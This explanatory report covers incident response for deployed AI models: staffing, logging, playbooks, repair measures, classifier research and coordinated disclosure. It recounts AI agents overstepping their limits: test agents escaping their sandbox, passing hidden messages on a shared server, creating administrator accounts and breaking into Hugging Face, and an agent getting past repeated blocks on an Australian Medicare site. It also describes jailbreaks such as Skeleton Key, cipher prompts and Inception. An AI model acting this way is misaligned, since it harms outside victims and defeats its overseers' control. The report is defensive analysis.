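The Coalition for Secure AI recommends staffing such a team with engineers who know the model, data scientists who know how training data reaches it, and security analysts with some knowledge of AI. It also recommends including lawyers, communications staff and people from the business side. In the pathogen case, an engineer could work out whether the classifier missed the request or never checked it. Somebody also has to judge whether the model's answer would help a person make the pathogen, but the coalition's list doesn't include a biologist. A developer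 could keep a biologist on call without hiring one for every shift.

Microsoft also warns that people who handle reports of AI abuse may have to read or look at violent and exploitative material for days, which can harm them psychologically and impair their judgement. It recommends scheduled breaks and structured handovers between shifts, and suggests learning from content moderation teams, which have dealt with this problem for longer.

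### Who may switch off a model

The coalition's guide includes an example of how to divide authority during an incident. Companies are supposed to adapt it.

| Task | Final say | Does the work | Advises | Kept informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Incident commander | AI engineer | – | Legal, communications |
| Investigate | AI engineer | AI engineer | Incident commander | Legal, communications |
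| Take a model offline | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal | Communications |
| Communicate with outsiders | Legal | Communications | Incident commander | AI engineer |
| Write the review | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal, communications | – |

Under this arrangement, the commander can withdraw a model at night without asking the chief executive. The commander should consult a lawyer first, so the company needs to have a lawyer on call or let the commander proceed when nobody answers. Warning an outside victim is harder because the legal department has the final say over external communications, so a company that adopts the table as written could stop an attack within minutes but not tell the victim until Monday.

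Speed also matters when a developer has to withdraw a model. A developer that needs a board meeting first couldn't meet a deadline like the 90 minutes US officials reportedly gave Anthropic for Fable 5.

The harm from acting too early depends on the action. Microsoft advises staff to escalate whenever they are unsure, because a false alarm does little harm and a delay can do a lot. That is true of waking a colleague, and usually of stopping an internal test, where the company mostly loses computing time. But withdrawing a public model can interrupt the work of many thousands of businesses. So it makes sense to let any on-call responder stop an internal test or block a particular prompt, but to let only the commander withdraw a public model.

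Someone also needs to be responsible for the decision to restart. The engineers who made the repair will often want to resume work, and they may be the least likely to notice what they missed. The coalition recommends that leadership approve the important stages of recovery.

### Logs that must already exist

After confirming the researcher's jailbreak, the team has to find out whether anyone else has used it, which requires records from before her email arrived. For each exchange, the coalition wants a company to store the time, the account, the full prompt and answer, the model version, and a code linking the exchange to the rest of the conversation. The company should also keep old versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

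Staff can search these records for prompts that resemble the researcher's and read what the model answered. Without the records, the developer can still block the technique but may never learn whether somebody already has usable instructions for making the pathogen. The coalition advises keeping the original output because the model may give a different answer if staff run the same prompt again.

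Agents need more extensive records, including every tool they used and every document they retrieved. Without these records, a developer can't tell which outside systems an agent reached, or whom to warn.

According to Microsoft, many organisations have not yet set up their AI systems to record signs of a possible incident, such as a sudden rise in user complaints or a change in a classifier's confidence. These organisations may first hear of an incident from customers or social media.

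Keeping these records conflicts with protecting privacy, for which AI companies often store little data, delete it soon and remove identifying details. Microsoft points out that these practices make it harder to establish what a user saw or how an attacker manipulated the model, and it advises companies to resolve this conflict before an incident. The coalition similarly recommends putting privacy controls on stored prompts and deciding, when designing the system, how long to keep data.

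One compromise would be to delete most conversations quickly and keep those that a classifier has flagged. This protects ordinary users' privacy, but it would also delete the record of a new jailbreak that the classifier missed, which is the record the developer most needs. Stored answers can also be dangerous if stolen, and a file of every successful biological jailbreak would be worth stealing, so few people should have access to it. The privacy objection is much weaker for a company's internal tests, which involve no customers, so there is little reason to delete those logs early.

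### Playbooks and exercises

A playbook is a set of prepared instructions for one type of incident. In the coalition's format, it gives staff steps for recognising the incident, judging its severity, containing it and restoring the service. It also contains messages the company has approved in advance, so staff don't have to wait for approval at night.

The coalition's sample playbook for prompt injection begins with software that scans for known attack patterns. If the injected instructions are in the user's own message, the system suspends the session and alerts a person to review it. If they came from a document the model retrieved, the system applies stricter checks or removes the content. If they are in an agent's settings, the agent goes offline. In each case, the system then alerts the security staff and records the event.

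The playbook ends when the scan finds nothing, so it could deal quickly with many copies of a known attack but would miss a new one. The team has to learn about new attacks some other way, such as from an outside report or an employee who notices something odd.

Playbooks also depend on what their writers can imagine. The coalition's guide has a category for "rogue" agents that take unexpected actions, and its example is an agent that closes a curtain when the user says thanks. Less than a year after the guide was published, OpenAI's agents did something much more serious when they broke into another company.

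Exercises can expose some of these gaps. The coalition recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented incident, as well as drills that measure how long people take to contain an incident. A drill could start at 2 a.m. and test whether the on-call engineer knows how to disable a model and whether the lawyer answers the phone.

The US government has run such exercises across organisations. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two, with participants from industry, the US government and other countries. In the first, according to CISA, participants worked through a simulated security incident involving an AI system and practised sharing information. The exercises contributed to a planned AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook for AI companies, security vendors and operators of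 critical infrastructure. They focused on cooperation between organisations, which is useful because an AI developer may have no contact at an organisation that its agent has harmed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and ran them in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. Agents running on the models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for a way to solve the test.

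The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents leave each other messages on a shared server and reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders trace the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that stopping it isn't required |
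| 5 July | The shared server has failed, and a second alert follows | Responders find that agents have taken control of the server, and take it offline |
| 6–7 July | – | OpenAI restores the server with new protections, reports a flaw to its maker and resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The next day, OpenAI asks as a customer whether its own data are affected |
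| 19 July | A third alert points to unusual activity inside OpenAI | Responders begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Evidence links the attack to OpenAI's agents | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and blocks the test |
| 21 July | – | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Responders established that agents were using the server to pass messages and to reach other parts of the network, but on-call staff misjudged how serious this was. They may not have been surprised to see hacking because the test involved hacking, although OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

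Stopping that one test might not have prevented the attack. On 5 July OpenAI responded much more forcefully, and agents were back on the internet less than three days later. The response was fast by the standards of ordinary software security. The team took the server offline on the day of the alert, removed the shared password from new work, blocked the vulnerable routes, and reported the flaw to the server's maker, JFrog, on 6 July.

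But repairing the server did not change the model's behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the message board and had unintended internet access. After the repair, its agents found another way to leave messages on the server. The incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the messages at the time, even though an internal team had seen some in May. Someone who worked on training might have asked what the model had learned from the board and whether it would look for a replacement. Those questions should have delayed the restart on 7 July.

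This complicates AISIRT's lesson that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities. The flaws in JFrog's software were cyber vulnerabilities that a security team could handle in the usual way, but the agents' tendency to look for forbidden routes was a problem with the model. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour doesn't always fit existing categories of safety or security incident, and that responding to it can require people from alignment, safety, security and later-stage training teams.

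OpenAI lost another six days between the end of the attack and the alert on 19 July. Its first contact with Hugging Face, on 17 July, was about the safety of its own data. When the two companies compared evidence on 20 July, Hugging Face said it had come across the name of OpenAI's server in its investigation. They might have made the connection on 17 July if they had compared evidence then, though OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the name.

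After the third alert, staff responded quickly. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. Preserved files contained Hugging Face passwords and access codes, so OpenAI contacted the company, which had already replaced two of these credentials while dealing with the attack.

Shutting down the research model took longer. By 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all work involving its family of models, but they found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. The coalition recommends a complete inventory of production models and their owners, but this was a research model. On 25 July OpenAI also stopped training and using the research model and others derived from it. It now reviews each use separately before letting work with such models resume.

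Most of this timeline is OpenAI's own account. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently assessed the agents' behaviour. On 28 July, Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that Hugging Face had also published a detailed technical timeline. He also found eight CVE numbers credited to OpenAI in JFrog's release notes, so the investigation helped other users of the same software.

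OpenAI is now writing rules for which behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents. It also plans to specify who may pause a test, isolate a system, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart. In July, these decisions went wrong or were made late. Whether the rules will help depends partly on who is on call, since the responders on 27 June already had enough information to be suspicious.

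### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, nine days before the first of those alerts, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered a restricted part of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page, the agent got past repeated blocks, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has found evidence that it reached patients' records.

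OpenAI discovered in August, while reviewing its models' behaviour, that its agent had hacked an Australian government website, according to The Geek's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал сайт австралийского правительства*. The company notified Services Australia, which runs the site, on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

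OpenAI notified the agency 84 days after the access. It took between 44 and 74 days to discover the access and another 10 to 40 days to tell the agency. These are ranges because The Geek gives only the month of discovery. Detection therefore accounts for more than half of the delay. Even if OpenAI had told the agency on the day it found out, the warning would have come at least six weeks after the access.

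The discovery may have come from the Hugging Face investigation, during which OpenAI reviewed millions of records of past training and test runs. If so, the company had kept the evidence of the June breach, but nobody had examined it closely enough. A rule to delete test logs after 30 days would have erased it before August. OpenAI also needed a faster way to search its logs for signs that an agent had entered someone else's system.

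Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian investigation will examine why the government's own systems failed to detect the breach.

The delay between discovery and notice is harder to excuse. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, but took at least ten days to inform Services Australia. The Hugging Face case was more urgent, since the company had just disclosed a serious attack, while the Medicare access was already weeks old. OpenAI said it had found activity involving several Australian government sites, and it may also have wanted to establish what the agent had done before giving notice. But it could have sent a first warning that reported only the activity it had found. Services Australia needed to check its server for files the agent had written, and could have started before OpenAI finished its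 review.

OpenAI then sent the notice to Services Australia's general email address, which Albanese called unacceptable, according to Kıbrıs Genç TV's *OpenAI Avustralya hükümetinin web sitesini hackledi* (in Turkish). A general inbox is a poor place for a security warning, for the same reason that CISA tells vendors to keep vulnerability reports out of customer support. Some of the further delay seems to have occurred on the Australian side, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages show delays in Canberra.

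In September OpenAI introduced new rules for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. According to Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, any employee can flag a possible incident, and OpenAI may publish some cases before it has finished investigating or fixing them. That should help with warnings like the one in May, which an internal team noticed but incident response leaders did not take up. It is less clear that the rules address the Medicare delay, because in serious cases involving third parties, security, legal and disclosure requirements take priority over quick publication. OpenAI could still warn a victim privately on the first day if someone on the response team has the authority to send the message and knows whom to contact.

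## How a weakness in a deployed model is repaired

If the response team confirms the researcher's pathogen jailbreak, it will have no faulty line of code to correct. It has to choose among measures that work around the weakness, and most of them also make the model less useful to people who did nothing wrong.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) drew up an early list of these measures in *Deployment Corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They sorted the measures into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people may use the model, restrictions on its features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. A company can combine measures from several groups.

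### Seven measures

The table lists the main options. The times are rough estimates for a company that has prepared each measure in advance.

| Measure | Time needed | What it fixes | What it breaks | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block accounts | Minutes | Stops known attackers | Locks out users blocked by mistake | Restore the accounts |
| Filter known prompts | Minutes to hours | Stops exact or near copies of an attack | Blocks harmless messages that match | Delete the filter |
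| Update a classifier | Hours to weeks | Stops the technique and similar ones | Refuses more harmless requests | Reinstate the old classifier |
| Remove a tool or permission | Minutes to hours | Limits what a hijacked agent can do | Stops tasks that need the tool | Give the tool back |
| Retrain the model | Weeks | Makes the model itself less willing | May cause needless refusals and other changes | Return to the earlier version |
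| Return to an earlier version | Hours | Removes weaknesses that came with the new version | Loses new abilities and recent fixes | Redeploy the new version |
| Withdraw the model | Minutes to hours | Stops all use through the company's servers | Interrupts every user | Relaunch after repair and testing |

Blocking an account leaves the jailbreak working for everyone else, and the attacker can often open a new account. If a jailbreak has already spread, a company can cut off everyone except approved customers. In one of the scenarios that O'Brien and colleagues invented, the company rejects this idea because the attackers could break into the approved accounts. A company can also cap the number of requests per hour, which slows an attack that needs thousands of them but does little to prevent a single dangerous answer.

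A filter for known prompts may simply block messages that contain a certain phrase. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), such rules are fast and consistent but can miss anything that depends on context. If the researcher's translation exercise asked for French and the rule blocks that wording, an attacker may get past it by asking for Portuguese.

Removing a tool limits the damage a successful attack can do. An email assistant that can no longer send mail can't forward anyone's invoices to a stranger. A milder fix keeps the tool but requires a person to approve each use. Neither helps with the pathogen jailbreak, because the harm there comes from the model's answer.

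Retraining comes closer than other repairs to fixing the cause of a weakness, but it usually doesn't remove it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training changes a model's surface behavior but leaves its abilities intact, so a reworded request may still succeed. Repeated patching of this kind can also make a model refuse ordinary medical questions. Some researchers are trying to remove the dangerous knowledge itself, which is called unlearning. However, a small amount of further training can often restore that knowledge, and the model may also infer the missing facts from related ones.

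Returning to an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the weakness. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company may have to withdraw older versions too when it can't tell whether they are safe.

Withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive as more people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, before either had many products built on it. Withdrawing a widely used model could break customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to reserve the right in their contracts to restrict a model, and to arrange a fallback for critical customers, such as a less capable system or human staff.

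Temporary measures also need someone to lift them. In another of their scenarios, people use agents to destabilise a small country's government, and the developer responds by capping requests per hour. The cap stays in place for several months, until the company has identified the attackers and added narrower restrictions. A company that never replaces such a cap will leave honest users with a worse product indefinitely.

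### Rapid response

For a jailbreak like the researcher's, updating a classifier is often the best compromise, because it is faster than retraining and covers more than a filter. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a developer can achieve this way after seeing only a few examples of an attack. They studied how well a developer could adapt, rather than continuing to seek a defence that would resist everything, because attackers had publicly broken even some of the best defences within hours of their release.

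"Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples" tests defenses against six known jailbreak strategies. One, called Skeleton Key, tells the model to add a warning before dangerous answers instead of refusing. Another writes the forbidden request in a cipher. The defender starts with a few successful attacks of each kind, or only one.

A second language model then generates many examples from each one by summarising the trick and writing new prompts that use it to request other things. Peng and colleagues made 1,000 attempts for each strategy and called the process jailbreak proliferation.

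Next, the defender builds a defence from the original attacks, the generated variants and a collection of harmless requests. The best of the five methods in the study was to train a guard, a classifier that checks each request before it reaches the model. The researchers set the guard's threshold so that it would refuse about as often as before.

They then ran three tests. The first used new attacks of the kinds the guard had seen, and the second used variants it had not seen. In the cipher strategy, for example, the guard had seen requests written in a Caesar cipher or numeric character codes, and the unseen variant used Morse code. The third test used harmless requests that people had sent to ChatGPT.

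Given one example of each attack strategy, the guard cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and of unseen variants by 93.6%, averaged over three models that included GPT-4o. Most of the benefit came from proliferation. When the guard trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, 12% of all attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of generated variants. Peng and colleagues also tested an automated form of prompt filtering, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block. It worked well on familiar attacks but much less well on unseen variants.

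Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. The increase would probably be a little larger on requests from other sources, because the training and test requests came from the same collection of chats, and the researchers acknowledge that the guard may have partly adapted to it.

The method depends on someone noticing successful jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a dangerous answer after sending it, even if checking every answer beforehand would be too slow or expensive. In the experiment, another AI system decided which attacks had succeeded, but a real developer has to find successful attacks in its logs or hear about them from someone like the researcher. If an attacker keeps a jailbreak private and the monitoring misses it, the developer has no example to learn from.

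Even quick detection may come too late. Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work best when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker needs a long series of answers. Blocking the pathogen jailbreak doesn't take back instructions that someone has already copied. A developer that relies on rapid response to limit biological misuse therefore needs strong safeguards before the first report arrives.

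The unseen variants were also chosen in advance, whereas real attackers would study the new guard and look for what it misses. This weakens Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply to Google, which relied on such experiments. The results are good evidence that individual jailbreak reports can help with repair, but they don't show that one report is enough to stop a whole class of attacks for long.

### Cheaper and more thorough classifiers

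The guard in these experiments checked only requests, which let the model answer without delay, but it could miss a request whose harm became clear only in the answer. Checking answers as well is more thorough but takes more computation, which later work has focused on reducing.

The Frontier Model Forum compares three kinds of classifier. A developer can instruct an existing language model to judge each message. This is easy to set up but expensive at scale, and attackers can get around it by splitting a request into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. A classifier trained for the purpose takes longer to build but is cheaper to run and can interrupt an answer while the model is still producing it. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that detects warning signs in the model's internal calculations. Probes add almost no delay and are quick to retrain, though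 they generally need retraining for each new version of the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that combines these methods. A classifier that needs little computation screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The classifiers judge each answer in the context of the whole conversation, because an earlier system that examined answers in isolation missed some attacks. The system also uses probes alongside the separate classifiers.

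The new system needs one fortieth of the computing power of the baseline, a classifier that examines complete exchanges. It refuses 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the model to answer all eight of the testers' forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. An attack could still have obtained good answers to some of them, and a few good answers about a pathogen might be enough to be dangerous.

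These figures measure how well a finished system resists attack, not how long a response team would take to update it after a new jailbreak. Probes that need little compute and can be retrained quickly should shorten that work.

### The repair of Fable 5

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities by asking it to "fix this code". Within 18 days of the government's order to restrict the model, Anthropic had trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also reports that government researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

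The update made the product worse for programmers because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This was hard to avoid because people so often ask models to fix code. The company didn't publish how many more requests the classifier blocks, so outsiders can't weigh the inconvenience against the benefit. It also gave no success rate for reworded versions of the technique, which an attacker would presumably try next.

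A programmer whose request is blocked gets a notice, and the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This makes a false alarm much less annoying than a refusal, so a developer can use a stricter classifier. But Opus 4.8 had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests, so an attacker may get much the same answer from it unless its safeguards intervene.

Whether the repair was worthwhile depends on how serious the jailbreak was, which is disputed. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, the repair inconvenienced many programmers for almost no gain in security, though it did get the model back on sale. The extra refusals were justified if, as officials argued, the technique could give attackers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

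### Several guards at once

A company can add more classifiers instead of making one stricter. Luo and Han compared such combinations in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, published in September 2026. They began with 19 attacks and 15 defences, and selected five strong attacks for the main tests. Each attack got a fixed number of tries, between 5 and 80, and counted as successful on a forbidden request if any try worked. This is a sensible measure because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

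The best single defence reduced attack success by about 80%. Measures that only rewrote the user's prompt, for instance by adding a safety reminder, reduced it by at most 30.5%, even when combined. The table shows the three combinations that Luo and Han recommend for different needs.

| Combination | Reduction in attack success | Loss of general usefulness | Added delay per answer | Borderline harmless requests refused |
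|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two guards on requests, a rewritten prompt and three guards on answers | 97.4% | 9.2% | 2.16 seconds | 7.6–8.0% |
| Two guards on requests and two on answers | 94.6% | 7.8% | 0.48 seconds | 7.2–8.0% |
| Two guards on requests | 86.7% | 9.6% | None | 1.2% |

The last column shows results for two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while the other columns cover older models. The combinations still worked well on the newer models, reducing attack success by 84.8% to 100%.

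The two measures of side effects give different results. General usefulness is based on a judging model's ratings of answers to ordinary questions, and the two guards on requests reduce it the most. But they also refuse the fewest borderline requests, which are harmless questions that sound dangerous. On GPT-5.4-mini, the largest combination improved general usefulness by 1.4% but refused 7.6% of the borderline questions. A company that measured only general usefulness would miss these refusals, which mainly affect users who work near sensitive subjects.

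The study covers only attacks where the user sends a single prompt, so it leaves out long conversations and prompt injection. Luo and Han also avoided the most advanced models, partly because their built-in safeguards stopped nearly every attack in early trials. They chose the attacks by testing them on models without added guards, so they may have missed some that work especially well against guards. The results are probably most useful to a company that builds a product on a smaller model and has to supply its own protection.

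### Repairs after prompt injection

The company or person who deployed a model often has to repair its weaknesses to prompt injection. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) examined how well such people do this, using records from an online game called Tensor Trust. Each player writes instructions telling a language model to guard a virtual bank account. Other players send text to the model and win money if it replies "access granted". Defenders can read every attack on their account and change their instructions.

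The records contain 563,349 attacks from June 2023 to February 2024, including tests that players ran on their own defences. Chen and colleagues grouped nearly identical attack texts into families and counted a breach the first time a family tricked a player's model into granting access. The account's owner returned to the game within a week in only 27% of the 12,531 breaches they analysed. In 78% of those cases, the owner also changed the defence within that week, usually by rewriting the instructions.

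An attack may stop working on a repaired account because the attackers have become careless, so the researchers compared attacks from the same family on the repaired account and on other players' accounts, before and after the repair. The success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more on the repaired account than on the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.3 to 36.2 points.

The size of the effect depended on how closely later attacks resembled the one that caused the breach. Success fell by 47.4 points more for exactly the same text than elsewhere, but by only 16.5 points more when families of attacks were defined more loosely. Rapid response also showed, under very different conditions, that repairs worked better on familiar attacks than on variants. Many repairs in the game failed even on the original attack. The exact text that had caused the breach still worked in 36% of later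 attempts after the defence was changed.

The 24.5-point estimate is based on 203 breaches, because the method needs attacks on both groups of accounts before and after the repair. Five families of attack account for 45% of its weight. Players decided when to repair their defences and attackers decided whether to return, so the study was not a controlled experiment. The players were using 2023 models to protect imaginary money. A company with trained classifiers and control over an agent's tools should do better than a player rewriting a paragraph.

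Showing defenders the full attack also gave them something to use against others. In 45% of the breaches after which the defender returned, the defender used an attack from the same family against someone else within a week. Attacking others was part of the game, so this doesn't predict what a hospital's technical staff would do with a working prompt injection. Still, it seems worth trying Chen and colleagues' suggestion of a tool that lets people test a new defence against an attack without being able to copy the attack's text.

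### Checking the repair

Players in Tensor Trust could test attacks on their own defences. When a player both ran such a test and deployed a change after a breach, the test came first in only 24% of cases. A developer should test a fix before deploying it whenever the delay is tolerable.

The team first reruns the reported attack many times on the same model version, with the same settings and in the same product, because one refusal proves little. The researcher's jailbreak originally succeeded in 41 of 60 attempts. If all 60 fail after the repair, the team can be fairly confident only that the success rate is now below 5%, because an attack that still works 5% of the time would fail 60 times in a row with a probability of about 5% (0.95 to the power of 60). To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, they need about 300 failures in a row.

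The team also has to test variants of the jailbreak. It can generate them automatically, as in *Rapid Response*, but it should keep some out of the training data. Otherwise the test will show only that the classifier recognizes examples it was trained on. Peng and colleagues made sure that the forbidden requests in their training and test sets didn't overlap. People should attack the repair too, since variants written by a language model may all resemble each other. The researcher who found the jailbreak is an obvious person to ask. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, so that the results err on the side of caution. Anthropic has also promised to share with the US government the safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks, so that they can be tested independently.

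False refusals need a separate test, and an average over all traffic can hide them. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a microbiologist doing legitimate work, and a new classifier refuses half of these. The overall refusal rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points, which equals the entire refusal rate that Perez and Sharma report for their system, but the microbiologists would find the product nearly useless. The team should test ordinary and borderline requests separately, and pay particular attention to the professions a repair is likely to affect.

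It should also test safeguards one at a time and together. Separate tests show which safeguard is weak, while a test of the whole system can reveal problems that arise only when they are combined. For example, Luo and Han mention that rewriting a user's prompt may change how a safeguard on the answers behaves.

Finally, the team should keep the case as a permanent test. Programmers call this a regression test and run it before each release to check that an old bug hasn't returned. It is at least as useful for models, since a new version may need new probes and further training can bring back behaviour that an earlier repair suppressed. The stored case should include both the attack and the harmless requests that the repair wrongly blocked. If it contains only the attack, each later update will tend to make the classifier stricter, and nobody will notice that it is blocking more harmless requests.

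### Models with published weights

Most of these measures require the developer to control the computers the model runs on. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because such restrictions are largely unenforceable once people have their own copies. The developer can't block their accounts, see their requests or switch their copies off. It can publish a guard to go with the model, but anyone who wants dangerous answers will leave it out. A company whose secret weights leak has the same problem with the leaked copies.

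Retraining doesn't help much either, because the old copies stay in use and people can also remove the new version's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which further training on as few as several dozen harmful examples quickly undid a model's safety training.

A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can still block accounts, add guards and remove tools on its own service. These measures protect against prompt injection, but they don't stop someone from running the model at home to get help with a pathogen.

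For that threat, the developer has to act before release, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This also removes knowledge that helps people develop vaccines, and it may not be enough, because models can sometimes combine harmless facts into dangerous advice. A determined user can restore the missing knowledge through further training or paste it into the prompt. But they have to find the material first, instead of getting it from the model with a jailbreak.

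## Who else is told, and when

Suppose the developer has blocked the researcher's pathogen jailbreak on its own servers. Her translation exercise also works on several other companies' chatbots, and their developers may not know about it. Someone has to decide whether to tell those developers, how much to tell them, and who else to tell.

### Who can use a warning

Other developers need the most detail, because each has to run the prompts on its own models to find out whether they are vulnerable. Companies that build on a model usually need less. A firm that sells a biology tutor based on the repaired model may not need to do anything if the new classifier also checks its traffic. But it needs a warning if it uses an older version or supplies its own filter. Cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic put it back on its own platforms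 first and promised to re-enable it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible. A repair may also have to reach each of these services.

A government that is told about a jailbreak can investigate people who have used it and ask other developers to check their own models. Whether to tell users depends on the weakness. A warning about a prompt injection lets a user disconnect her mailbox from the assistant until the developer fixes the problem. Ordinary users can do almost nothing about a jailbreak, so an early public warning would mainly help attackers.

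For now, whoever finds a flaw usually has to tell everyone affected. AI researchers have repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report a flaw that affected several developers, and the answer was often to file a separate report in each system. Eight of the twelve systems Longpre and colleagues studied do some coordination with other organisations, but recipients don't share reports by default. A researcher who has signed an NDA may not be free to tell the other organisations herself.

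### Tracking several repairs at once

In 2022 CERT/CC published Vultron, a protocol for cases that involve several vendors. It separates three things that people tend to confuse when they ask how a case is going.

Participants in a coordinated disclosure can track three things. The first is whether each participant has received the report, judged it valid, accepted or deferred the work, and closed the case. The second is the embargo, which someone proposes and the others accept or ask to revise, and which eventually ends. The third is the state of the vulnerability, recorded as six yes-or-no facts. Three can differ between vendors, namely whether the vendor knows about the flaw, whether its fix is ready, and whether that fix has been deployed. The other three are the same for everyone: whether the public knows about the flaw, whether an exploit is public, and whether attacks have occurred.

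Four days after the researcher's report, the facts specific to each developer might look like this.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Accepted | Accepted | Received, not yet checked |
| Knows about the jailbreak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repair ready | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repair in use | Yes | No | No |

The embargo can continue as long as the public doesn't know about the vulnerability, the prompts aren't online and nobody has seen an attack. Under Vultron, a change in any of these is a reason to end the embargo, because secrecy then offers much less protection.

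Each developer can be at one of four stages, from unaware of the vulnerability to fully repaired, and three facts common to all developers can each be true or false. A case with one developer has 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible states, and a case with three has 4 × 4 × 4 × 8 = 512. One developer's report that it has fixed the vulnerability is therefore little help in judging whether it is safe to publish.

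Vultron's yes-or-no facts, such as whether a fix is ready, fit AI models imperfectly because repairs to models are rarely complete. The participants therefore need to agree on how well a repair must work before it counts as ready. Otherwise one developer could declare itself finished after adding a filter that blocks only the exact prompts in the report.

CERT/CC has handled a case much like the researcher's. In April 2025 it published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. In the first, called Inception, the user asks the chatbot to imagine a fictional scenario, then another in which it has no safety rules. Inception worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In the second, the user asks how the chatbot should not answer a request, then alternates between ordinary questions and forbidden ones. CERT/CC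 considered the jailbreaks low in severity by themselves but saw their success on so many services as a sign of a systemic weakness. Some of the companies changed their services in response.

This time CERT/CC could tell whom to notify, because a few well-known companies run the most popular chatbots. It could not do so for its earlier notice about systems trained by gradient descent. But even the new notice's short description was enough for a reader to start experimenting. That may be acceptable for a low-severity jailbreak, but a notice about the pathogen technique would have to leave out more.

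### Four channels, two of them working

Developers and researchers have two working channels for sharing a jailbreak and two that are proposed or unconfirmed.

| Channel | Who shares with whom | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies with one another | In place; extent of use not public |
| FLARE-AI and CERT/CC | Researchers with developers and coordinators | CERT/CC operating; FLARE-AI at an early stage |
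| Clearinghouse proposed by Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Researchers with an independent body, which tells developers and governments | Proposal |
| US interagency clearinghouse | Companies with government agencies | Ordered in June; start of work unconfirmed |

The Forum's agreement is probably the quickest way for large developers to warn each other, because members don't have to negotiate terms during an emergency. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether members would warn each other about embarrassing jailbreaks, or only about ones the recipient had already found.

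FLARE-AI, released in July, can send the researcher's report directly into CERT/CC's coordination process, but developers can still decline to take part. If a developer ignores the report, CERT/CC can publish a notice. This puts some pressure on developers, though CERT/CC would have good reason not to publish a notice about a dangerous jailbreak.

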